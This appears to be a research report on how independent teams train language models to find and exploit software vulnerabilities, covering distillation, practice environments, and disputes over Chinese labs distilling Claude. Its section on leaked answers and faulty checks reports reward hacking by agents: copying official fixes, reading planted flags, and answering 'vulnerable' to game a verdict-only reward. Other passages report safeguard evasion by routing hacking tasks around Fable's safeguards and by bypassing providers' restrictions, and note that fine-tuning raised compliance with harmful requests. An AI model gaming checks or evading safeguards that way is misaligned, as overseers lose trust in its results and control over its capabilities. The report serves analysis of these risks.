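With this approach, the second model could invent results that no real computer would produce. The team filtered out trajectories that were badly formatted or did not fit the write-up, but it had no real system on which to test whether a command would have worked.

The other paper, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used real environments built from 658 challenges in pwn.college, a teaching archive at Arizona State University. Setting up one challenge by hand can take an expert up to an hour. The team automated the setup with a language model, and 98% of the resulting environments passed its reliability tests. Existing open-weight models solved 274 of the challenges. The team kept at most two successful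 trajectories per challenge, 486 in total, and fine-tuning on these raised Qwen3-32B's score on the same three benchmarks from 22.0% to 31.9%.

CTF-Dojo thus achieved most of Cyber-Zero's improvement with about a twentieth of the data, and its score was only slightly lower. The real environments probably helped, but the two sets of trajectories also came from different challenges and partly from different models. The 32-billion-parameter model's performance rose almost linearly as the number of trajectories grew to 486, so more data would probably have helped. Zhuo and colleagues named the fixed supply of challenges as a limit of their method and reinforcement learning as the natural next step.

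### CyberFactory and OpenAegis

A year later, *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same loop to real software and a much larger model. The team, from Beihang University, IQuest Research and two other institutions, drew its tasks from three sources. ARVO, a research archive, was the easiest to use because it already pairs vulnerable and repaired builds of open-source programs. For other OSS-Fuzz flaws, the team had to search a project's history for the change that fixed the flaw. Ordinary CVE records were the hardest to use, since they typically give only a range of affected versions and general information about the weakness. The team dropped tasks that existing models could solve straight away.

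GLM-5.2 served as the teacher. It used a written guide to vulnerability analysis that gave a general procedure for inspecting code, exploring possible inputs and testing the evidence, but no answers to particular tasks. The guide helped GLM-5.2 solve more CyberGym tasks in less time, with 46.5% solved in fifteen-minute attempts, compared with 43.3% in one-hour attempts without it. The team fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 on the trajectories that passed the checks, along with material on repairing flaws and answering security questions, and named the resulting model OpenAegis.

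| Model | Parameters | CyberGym, one hour per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (base checkpoint) | 397 billion | 29.6% |
| GLM-5.2 (teacher) | 744 billion | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 1 trillion | 51.7% |
| OpenAegis | 397 billion | 58.1% |

OpenAegis did better than its teacher and almost twice as well as the checkpoint it started from, seemingly in part because it learned to work the way the guide recommends. The original Qwen 3.5 almost never carried out the guide's exploration and validation steps. OpenAegis carried out each of them more than once per attempt on average, although it didn't have the guide during the test. It also compiled programs with a memory-error sanitizer far more often (1,795 times across all attempts, against 155) and was less likely to submit one guess after another.

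This is good evidence that a team without its own foundation model can greatly improve an existing one on a specific task, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. CyberGym's tasks come from ARVO and OSS-Fuzz, which also supplied much of the training material. Yang and colleagues describe how they built the training set but do not mention removing CyberGym's tasks from it, and any overlap would inflate the score. The comparison with Kimi K2.7 is also uncertain, because the harness summarises an agent's work when a session grows too long, and OpenAegis was trained on trajectories that used the same method. Without the summaries, OpenAegis scored 52.1%, about the same as Kimi K2.7 with the standard harness.

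OpenAegis was also below the frontier. Kimi K3 had scored 82.9% on CyberGym a month earlier, though under different conditions. Yang and colleagues describe their evaluation as limited by the available CVE material, the benchmark's coverage and the one-hour budget.

The training ran on 256 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI training. A university group or a start-up could rent that many, which is far more than a hobbyist owns but a tiny fraction of what pre-training a leading model takes. The team published its practice tasks, so others can reuse them.

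### The cost and supply of environments

Experts report spending 5 to 24 hours rebuilding a single CVE as a working task, according to Luo, Zhang and colleagues in *CVE-Factory* (2026). Their system of cooperating agents automates this work and took 48 minutes per CVE on average. With twenty copies running at once, it rebuilt 215 CVEs in under five hours. They used it to produce more than 1,000 training environments in which the task is to repair a flaw. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on trajectories from these environments raised its score from 5.3% to 35.8% on a benchmark of recent vulnerabilities.

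Even with automation, the supply of practice material is limited. The CVE catalogue gained 7,152 entries in December 2025 alone, but many of them cannot be used for training. Some concern commercial software that nobody outside the company can rebuild, some need particular hardware, and others say too little about the flaw. Luo and colleagues filtered out such cases before trying to rebuild 454 recent CVEs, but only 66.2% of the results passed a manual check. Practice material is therefore biased towards open-source programs, whereas attackers are often interested in commercial products and network equipment. The supply also grows only as fast as people find and disclose flaws, unless developers plant new ones in existing programs, as *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does.

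### Leaked answers and faulty checks

Training rewards a model for passing the check, however it does so. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model passes without doing the intended task. Reward hacking does more damage in training than in a test, because training makes the model more likely to do it again.

The simplest way for a model to cheat on these tasks is to find an existing answer. When Xiaomi trained its models to repair ordinary software bugs, some agents downloaded a newer release of the program and copied the official fix. Xiaomi cut off network access, removed leftover files that could give away the solution, and set a separate agent to look for remaining shortcuts. That agent repeatedly found more, including many that nobody had noticed, and Xiaomi kept repairing the environments until the agent found none. In the final training run, auditors confirmed cheating in fewer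 than 2% of trajectories, which doesn't include any cheating they missed.

CTF challenges are especially vulnerable to shortcuts, because many have public solutions and the program usually checks only the flag. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six models. Depending on the benchmark, only 62–87% of the flags that agents recovered followed a demonstrated exploit. In some of the remaining cases, the agent had legitimately worked out the answer in its reasoning, but in others it had read a flag left in plain view or remembered it. CTF-Dojo verified its training trajectories by the flag alone, so Milner and colleagues warn that the model may have been trained to imitate such shortcuts. They also cite *CTFusion* (2026), in which agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in a widely reused collection but only 6.3% in live competitions.

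The check can also be wrong. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 CyberGym tasks and found that in 22.4% of them the description, the patch and the software versions were not fully consistent about the flaw. In one task, GLM-5.3 was supposed to trigger a flaw in one part of a font library. It triggered a different flaw in another part and still passed, because the repaired version fixed both. When Ding and Wu counted only inputs that hit the intended flaw, GLM-5.3's score fell from 85.3% to 78.8%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because language models made many of these judgements and Ding and Wu say that someone else should validate them.

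When used as a training signal, the two-sided check may reward a model for triggering the wrong flaw. If the official patch was incomplete, it may also penalise a correct answer for crashing both versions. Xiaomi therefore replaced it with a program that compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original report. This program takes little compute and returns the same result every time. It can still be wrong because, as Ding and Wu point out, a single flaw can cause several types of crash, and two different flaws can cause crashes in the same function.

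Checks that look only at a final yes or no are even easier to game. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes models that learned to judge whether code was vulnerable. When the reward covered only the verdict, the model drifted towards answering "vulnerable" and gave that answer for both the flawed and the repaired version in 31.7% of pairs. The figure was 19.0% when the reward also covered the type of weakness and the evidence the model cited. Developers can find some gaps in their checks in advance. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), weaker models made the checks on several sets of computing tasks harder for stronger models to cheat.

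### How far the practice carries over

A real program is usually far larger than a CTF challenge and, unlike a challenge, is not guaranteed to contain a flaw that can be exploited. Lbath and colleagues conclude that skill from CTF tasks transfers poorly to real software, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that CTF-based tests may overestimate how well models would do in real engagements. The gains from Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo were all measured on other CTF challenges, so they are weak evidence that the training improves attacks on real systems.

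Practice on real software has a similar problem, because most of it ends once the model makes the program crash. Xiaomi included vulnerability reproduction in the reinforcement learning for its MiMo-V2.6 models, which it released as Pro (about a trillion parameters) and Flash (310 billion). The table compares them with Xiaomi's previous model and a leading closed model.

| Test | MiMo-V2.5 Pro | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | MiMo-V2.6 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
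|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (corrected by Xiaomi) | 40.0% | 95.1% | 94.0% | – |
| ExploitBench | 16.6% | 25.3% | 47.9% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | 0.2% | 6.0% | 17.8% | 30.3% |

The smaller model matched the larger one on reproducing flaws, the task both had practised, but did only about half as well on ExploitBench and a third as well on ExploitGym. Both trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on exploits. Intensive practice seems able to bring even the smaller model close to the ceiling on a checkable task, while the next step, writing exploits, still seems to depend heavily on general ability. The practice tasks may not account for the whole improvement, because security tasks made up only 4% of the reinforcement learning and Xiaomi changed other parts of the training between versions. The CyberGym scores are not comparable with other developers' scores, because Xiaomi first corrected tasks that it considered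 faulty.

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash, across all subjects. A well-funded start-up could afford that, although Xiaomi started from its own foundation models. In principle, a team could train a model to write exploits in the same way, since a program can check exploits as reliably as crashes. Finding enough tasks is difficult, though. ExploitGym and ExploitBench together have fewer than a thousand, while OSS-Fuzz has far more confirmed flaws.

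## What a stronger teacher model adds

OpenAegis learned from trajectories that GLM-5.2 produced, and the small model that learned to gain root on Linux computers began by copying a larger one. A team that trains a model this way pays for the stronger model's answers but not for the research and computing used to build that model. But the team also supplies practice tasks and a checking program, so a better score does not show how much the teacher contributed.

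### Forms of distillation

Distillation trains a student model to produce outputs more like those of a teacher model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, discusses the term in his Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He explains that it originally meant matching the probabilities a teacher gives to each possible next word, but now usually means training on text written by a stronger model.

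The usual procedure is imitation, which is supervised fine-tuning with the teacher's successful trajectories as the set *S*. Imitation needs only the teacher's text, so it works even with a closed model. It is weaker on long tasks because the examples cover only situations the teacher got into. When the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has no example to follow, and over hundreds of steps such mistakes add up.

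In on-policy distillation, the student makes the attempts itself. At each token, the procedure compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's and brings them closer together:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; \tau \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \sum_t \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid h_t) \log \frac{p_\theta(v \mid h_t)}{q(v \mid h_t)} \right]$$

As before, *x* is a task, τ is an attempt and *h*ₜ is everything that came before token *t*. The new symbols are *v*, which runs over every token the student could write next, and *q*, the teacher's probability for that token. The inner sum is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Suppose a student has just written a repair for the badge printer and is equally likely to test it or submit it untested, while the teacher would test it nine times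 out of ten. The divergence is then 0.51. If training raises the student's chance of testing to 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04, and it would reach zero if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's.

The divergence is "reverse" because the student's own probabilities weight the sum. It penalizes the student heavily for doing something the teacher would almost never do, but only lightly for leaving out some of the teacher's good options. A small student can therefore settle on one reliable way of doing a task. The student also gets feedback at every token, so it can learn from ten failed attempts, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would teach it nothing. But the procedure needs the teacher's probabilities, and Lambert points out that providers of closed models don't give customers the information it requires, so an independent team has to use an open-weight teacher.

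A team can also fine-tune a model on its own checked successes, without a stronger model. Some researchers call this self-distillation. It mostly makes the model more reliable at tasks it already completes some of the time. It is also a useful control, because any improvement must come from the tasks and the checking rather than from a better teacher.

### The CyberForge experiment

In August 2026, Lbath and colleagues, from the US standards agency NIST, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland, published an experiment that included this control. They planted flaws in 80 open-source C and C++ programs, typically by changing two lines. They accepted a flaw if the altered program still passed all its own tests and some input triggered the flaw only in the altered version. Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 met both conditions. Generating these flaws and collecting the teachers' trajectories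 cost about $1,000 in electricity and API charges, which almost any team with access to the hardware could afford.

Two teacher models then tried to repair the planted flaws. They worked offline and could not see the original code. GPT-5.4-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, produced 1,194 successful trajectories, and Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters, produced 880. Lbath and colleagues trained three sizes of Gemma 4 on each set, so in one of the six combinations Gemma 4 31B was trained on its own trajectories. They tested the students on 150 SEC-bench repair tasks based on real vulnerabilities.

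| Student | Before training | Taught by Gemma 4 31B | Taught by GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (smallest) | 6.0% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| *The teacher's own score* | – | 58.0% | 74.0% |

The largest student gained 6.7 points from training on its own successful trajectories and 14.7 from training on those of GPT-5.4-mini, so nearly half of the improvement was possible without a stronger teacher. The comparison doesn't isolate the teacher's effect, because GPT-5.4-mini also supplied about a third more trajectories, and quantity mattered. In a separate test, the 12B student scored 3.6% after training on 220 of Gemma's trajectories, which was worse than with no training, 12.1% with 440 and 16.0% with 880. Lbath and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so some of the 12-task difference between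 the two 31B students may be due to chance.

The choice of teacher hardly mattered for the smaller students. With the better teacher, the 12B model solved one more task and the E4B model solved two fewer. After learning from GPT-5.4-mini, the E4B model could no longer solve any of the nine tasks it had solved before, and it learned to solve only 14% of the tasks that its teacher could solve and it originally could not. Lbath and colleagues suspect that the student's capacity was the limit. If so, a strong teacher is most valuable to a team that already has a strong checkpoint.

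The 12B student learned to test its code changes. Before training, it edited code repeatedly without checking it, and tested a change in only 20.7% of tasks. Training raised this to 82.7%, which explains the whole improvement, because the model's success rate on the tasks it tested stayed flat. The 31B student already tested its work in 92.7% of tasks before training. It improved mostly because its repairs got better, which raised its success rate on tested tasks by 10.1 points.

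This is indirect evidence about offensive skill. The students learned to repair flaws, which requires understanding them but not exploiting them, and GPT-5.4-mini is well below the frontier. So the experiment doesn't measure how much exploit-writing ability a student could learn from a model like Mythos Preview.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

A common argument holds that a team relying on distillation will always stay behind the model it copies. Its premises are roughly these:

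1. Everything the student learns comes from the teacher's outputs.
2. Those outputs contain no more skill than the teacher has.
3. Training cannot give the student a skill that is missing from its training data.

If all three are true, the teacher's level is a ceiling.

A student can in principle surpass its teacher by combining what it learns with abilities from its own pre-training. The 31B student taught by GPT-5.4-mini solved 109 of the 150 SEC-bench tasks. It could already solve 79 of those 109 before this training, and its teacher could solve 20 of the other 30.

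The checking program also makes the training data better than the teacher. Suppose a teacher repairs a certain flaw in three attempts out of ten. The student trains only on the three successes, and if it copied them perfectly it would repair that flaw every time. A model can therefore improve by learning from itself. Gemma 4 31B rose from 58.0% to 64.7% when it was its own teacher, so the teacher's usual performance is not a ceiling. The gain carried over poorly to unfamiliar material. On PatchEval, a set of 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python, the self-taught model improved by only 0.2 points under the stricter scoring.

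Students may also acquire skills that neither they nor their teachers had, but this is less certain. The 31B student solved ten SEC-bench tasks that both its teacher and its earlier self had failed. It also scored 14.8% on PatchEval against its teacher's 13.0%, although all of its training examples were in C and C++. But the PatchEval lead is only about four tasks, and the teacher might have solved some of those ten SEC-bench tasks on a second try. Lbath and colleagues also report that the two 31B students together solved 82.0% of SEC-bench, more than GPT-5.4-mini, but that comparison gives the students two attempts per task and the teacher one.

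OpenAegis beat GLM-5.2 by a much wider margin on CyberGym, though overlap between its training and test tasks may have helped. Interconnects gives an example from Anthropic, a leading laboratory, whose Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. Lambert attributes this largely to distillation from internal versions of Opus, though he is inferring it from outside the company.

A student can therefore surpass its teacher, but the teacher still limits how far it can go. If the teacher never completes a browser exploit, the student has no successful example to imitate. On-policy distillation ties the student more closely to the teacher, because its objective is minimized when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. To train a student well beyond its teacher, a team will usually need to add reinforcement learning, which requires tasks that the student can sometimes solve.

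### The allegations and the replies

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. The campaigns mainly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, and Anthropic did not list hacking among the targets. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method and that leading laboratories routinely use it on their own models. It said it was highly confident that it had identified the three companies correctly, based on internal records that outsiders cannot inspect and, in some cases, corroboration from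 other companies.

None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot had not responded when NDTV published *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. But Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

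Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Fable played a large part in training Kimi K3. Fable could still have contributed late in post-training, and the dates are not evidence against a contribution from older Claude models, which had been available for months.

China's government replied more formally on 9 September, when its commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It accused the United States of double standards, because American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the ministry also objected to the terms that the Chinese companies had allegedly broken, calling their geographic restrictions overly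 broad and unfair.

The point about American companies has some support. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data with several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so using it did not require bypassing a provider's access restrictions. Other critics pointed to Anthropic's own record. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors over its training data.

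In September, Anthropic made much larger claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report covers seven Chinese developers, including Z.AI and Xiaomi, whose models appear in earlier sections.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
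| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.AI | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days |

SenseTime, the seventh, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Alibaba allegedly used its transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, the checkpoint OpenAegis started from. If so, some independent teams are already using skill that came from Claude, even if they never query a closed model themselves.

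The American accounts don't fully agree. NSA, CISA and FBI's September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), repeats that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable data for Kimi K3. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and only one distillation case involved Fable or Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes was by Z.AI.

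There is independent evidence that Kimi K3 learned from some version of Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Text written by Claude is now common on the internet, so this doesn't prove a deliberate campaign. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

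### How much distillation explains

It is much harder to say how much these exchanges improved anyone's models. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Fox News in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the company could not quantify the gains precisely but considered them "substantial". Anthropic has since said that distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected, but it gave no figures. Just Security, a publication on law and national security, cites the Brookings Institution's more cautious view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories get close to the frontier with far less computing power.

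The US agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is poor evidence of benefit, because a company can collect a lot of data that does little to improve its models. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which is puzzling because GPT-5 came out months after R1 and could have helped only with later versions.

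In February, Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial to DeepSeek, MiniMax or Moonshot. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, nearly all of them from MiniMax and Moonshot. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3, and Lambert thought it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, though he judged DeepSeek's share negligible. The September figures weaken the part of his argument based on volume, because at the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's exchanges alone would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens.

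The other part of the sceptics' case is about reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that another model's outputs mainly help a student get started, and that the large gains come afterwards. DeepSeek had already shown with R1 that reinforcement learning could produce a reasoning model without that start, though less efficiently. Millidge works at Zyphra, a company that distils from other models, and so has practical experience and a stake in the answer. Lambert's *How distillation is used today*, written after Kimi K3's release, agrees that distillation is becoming less important. It adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse.

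Klein answers that distillation lets a company extract abilities that someone else developed through reinforcement learning. Both sides could be right, since a student model can copy what its teacher gained from reinforcement learning and then be trained further in the same way. A bigger problem for the sceptics is that the accused companies allegedly used Claude for more than imitation. According to Anthropic's September account, Alibaba used it to help develop reinforcement learning environments, and Z.AI used it to write tasks, build tests and score training data. Millidge says the real bottlenecks are varied environments and reliable checks. If Claude helped to supply those, cutting off access would hurt the companies more than Millidge expects, even if copied answers matter little.

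Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, and would hurt stand-alone AI laboratories more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same large model with and without the teacher's help, as Lbath and colleagues did on a small scale. No party to the dispute has produced such a comparison.

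### Whether hacking skill transfers

Even if distillation explains much of the general progress, it may explain less of the progress in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is why Kimi K3 did so much worse on exploits than on general tests. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced offensive requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that work. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

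This is plausible, but a shortage of checkable exploit tasks would produce the same pattern. Anthropic also reports contrary evidence from its own research. It found that distillation from a frontier model could help a student model acquire dangerous cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about cybersecurity, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic published no numbers for this either, so it's unclear whether the effect extends to tasks as specialised as browser exploits.

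Anthropic alleges that Z.AI specifically targeted hacking skill before it released GLM-5.3. Z.AI's researchers reportedly turned public vulnerability data into capture-the-flag challenges and had another American laboratory's top model solve them, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. They had first tried Fable but gave up because its cyber safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry. If both accounts are right, Fable's safeguards protected its own skills but did not stop Z.AI from reaching a similar level. How much the borrowed solutions contributed is unknown, because Z.AI's model could have practised on the challenges without a teacher.

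## What independent teams have built, and what they borrowed

A team that trains its own hacking model can be independent in three senses. It may have few people, use little computing power, or do without other developers' models. Teams are often independent in one sense but not another. For example, one engineer can rent thousands of GPUs, and a laboratory with hundreds of staff can train on a competitor's outputs.

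A team without its own foundation model borrows at least a checkpoint, and it may also borrow a teacher model, a harness, or models that build its practice tasks. It keeps any weights it has downloaded, but it can lose access to a closed model if the provider shuts the team's account.

### How seven people built Feyospace-v1

Li and six colleagues, who built Feyospace-v1, make the boldest claim for small teams, concluding that "frontier-level post-training need not be confined to large research organizations". They fine-tuned three open-weight checkpoints from Alibaba's Qwen family, each on the same 164,269 trajectories, without reinforcement learning.

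The approach resembles CyberFactory's but uses far more practice material. The team built 69,854 working environments from 343,214 CVE records, whereas CVE-Factory had produced roughly 1,000. It went through 428,000 past changes to the Linux kernel and turned 12,993 into tasks. It also used 9,312 CTF challenges from its own collection and 1,377 environments based on routers, cameras and other devices. For 374 of the device environments, it needed the physical hardware, which it bought in a Shenzhen electronics market or rented from vendors with unsold stock.

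Before adding trajectories that passed the automatic check to the training set, the team used language models to screen them for leaked answers, tampering with the check and claims that the record did not support. This screening accepted 85%, rejected 6% and flagged 9% for human review. Only the strongest model available was reliable enough, so auditing the trajectories cost the team more than generating them.

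The team used other companies' models for much of the work. For each coding project, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built the first practice environment, and two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4 Flash, built the rest by following that example. Many models, some of them free, screened the kernel changes. The team ran its tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A human expert stepped in on tasks that no available teacher model could solve, so some of the skill in the data came from the team itself.

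The paper also describes bypassing model providers' restrictions. According to its ethics statement, the team kept this out of the final training data.

### Inherited and added skill

All three models improved on CyberGym, by 23.76 percentage points on average. The last column of the table shows the checkpoint's score divided by the trained model's score.

| Trained model | Base checkpoint | CyberGym before | CyberGym after | Share already in the checkpoint |
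|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feyospace-s0 | Qwen 3.6, 35 billion parameters | 9.75% | 51.29% | 19% |
| Feyospace-s1 | Qwen 3.8, 27 billion parameters | 54.51% | 63.24% | 86% |
| Feyospace-s2 | Qwen 3.5, 122 billion parameters | 29.07% | 50.07% | 58% |

The checkpoint the team started from therefore already achieved about 86% of the best model's score. On CTF challenges, the figure was 87%. Across three test sets, Feyospace-s1's starting checkpoint scored 45.5% and the final model scored 52.2%.

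This measure is crude and unfair to a team that starts from a strong checkpoint, because fewer unsolved tasks remain. One way to correct for that is to divide the gain by the percentage of tasks the checkpoint failed. After this adjustment, training recovered 46% of the failures for Feyospace-s0, 30% for Feyospace-s2 and 19% for Feyospace-s1. The same data still helped the strongest checkpoint least. Its remaining tasks may have been harder, or Alibaba may already have taught it much of what the trajectories contained.

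The second explanation is plausible because Alibaba had already post-trained Qwen 3.8 for long tasks with tools. According to Qwen's model card, it scored 42.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 13.3% for the Qwen 3.6 model of the same size. The card lists no hacking test, so we can only guess how much of this gain carried over to security. But the inherited 86% includes a large company's post-training as well as its pre-training.

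For Feyospace-s0 the measure probably errs in the other direction, by overstating the team's contribution. It attributes 81% of the final score to the team's work, but the trajectories would have been useless to a model that could not already read code. Some of the gain also seems to reflect better working habits rather than new skill, and the scores alone don't separate the two. On a sample of 200 tasks, the original model submitted more than one input on 49 and more than ten on 20, often using the checking program's replies to guide its next guess. After training, those counts fell to 7 and 2. Li and colleagues read the attempts and concluded that the trained model was building better-aimed inputs before it submitted anything.

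Overlap between the training tasks and the test may also have helped. For its coding tasks, the team removed any project that appears in public benchmarks, but it does not report doing so for the environments built from CVE records.

In the table, unmodified Qwen 3.8 scored 54.51% on CyberGym, higher than either Feyospace-s0 or Feyospace-s2 after training. It has fewer parameters than either, although it uses all of them at every step and the other two do not. A small team working on one of the older checkpoints would therefore have got a better CyberGym score by using the newer one without further training.

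### Against the open models of the day

Li and colleagues also ran larger, unmodified open-weight models in the same harness. DeepSeek-V4 Flash scored 70.74% and GLM-5.3 scored 80.6%, with Kimi K3 slightly higher. Feyospace-s1 ranked first among models of about its size on 1 September and tenth on CyberGym's official leaderboard. Its score was about three times the highest in Wang and colleagues' first results, from 2025, but 17 points below that of an unmodified open-weight model.

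The gap widened one day after Li and colleagues published, when DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 9 September (vLLM, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*). The model scored 88.1% on CyberGym in DeepSeek's own comparison (The Next Web, *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*).

Feyospace-v1 did not reach frontier level as defined here. The claim could be read more generously, as saying that a small team can train a given model about as well as a large laboratory can. For a rough comparison, DeepSeek raised V4 Flash's CyberGym score from 38.7% to 76.7% between April and July, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026). The model's size and architecture stayed the same, and noze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* attributes the whole improvement to new post-training.

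That is a gain of 38 points, slightly less than Feyospace-s0's 41.5. As a share of the tasks each model had previously failed, DeepSeek's gain was 62% and Li and colleagues' was at most 46%. The comparison is loose, because the two groups started from very different models and DeepSeek tested in its own harness. (Li and colleagues almost certainly tested the July version too, and got a score six points lower.) Still, it gives the generous reading some support. Seven people were only somewhat worse than DeepSeek at teaching a model to reproduce known flaws. But they could not start from a model like DeepSeek's, which the company had pre-trained on more than 32 trillion tokens.

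A 27-billion-parameter model can also run on a single well-equipped workstation, while models with hundreds of billions of parameters usually need a server with several GPUs. The leaderboard does not measure this practical advantage.

### Little progress on exploits

ExploitBench has five tiers, and none of the three Feyospace models reached the top two, which cover access to memory outside V8's sandbox and full control of the program.

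The team had built 1,601 practice environments in which the goal was a complete exploit, more than ExploitBench and ExploitGym combined, and each had a reference exploit known to work. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a fourth Qwen model, with 125 billion parameters, on the exploit portion of their data. Before training, the model had only triggered bugs. Afterwards, it gained control of memory inside the sandbox on two V8 bugs but never escaped the sandbox. Its coverage of the test's milestones rose from 12.96% to 19.05%.

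Even with a good supply of checkable exploit tasks, imitation produced only a modest gain, which weakens the idea that small teams trail on exploits mainly because such tasks are scarce. Reinforcement learning or a larger checkpoint might help more. Li and colleagues are trying both, and report that early runs with a model of about 300 billion parameters have produced complete exploits in several cases, though they describe these results as preliminary.

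### Why the strongest teachers taught badly

This project's results may explain Lambert's observation that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Student models with fewer than roughly 300 billion parameters did not learn reliably from the trajectories of Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, which reason in a short, compressed style. The same students learned well from GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Kimi K2.7, which are weaker but write out their reasoning in more detail.

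Li and colleagues suspect that the terse teachers leave out steps that a small model cannot fill in. A small model trained on those teachers' output may learn to write short answers without learning the reasoning needed to reach them. The team therefore chose teachers by how explicit their reasoning was as well as how often they succeeded.

On 65 tasks that all six models solved, before and after training, the trained models used 13–18% fewer reasoning tokens than the checkpoints they started from, even though their teachers' reasoning was much longer than the checkpoints'.

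The evidence for the finding about terse teachers is thin, because it rests on the team's experience and its reading of individual cases. The paper gives no scores for students trained by each kind of teacher. If the finding holds up, a small team working with small models gains less from the most advanced closed models than one might expect, though a team able to train a model of 300 billion parameters or more might not face the same limit. All three of the teachers named as effective are open-weight, so nobody can revoke access to them.

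### More compliance with harmful requests

Li and colleagues also tested how often their models complied with 500 harmful requests on subjects such as malware and phishing. They tested the requests first as single messages and then in longer conversations in which the person asking kept adapting. Across three models and both kinds of test, the trained models complied more often than the original checkpoints in five of six comparisons.

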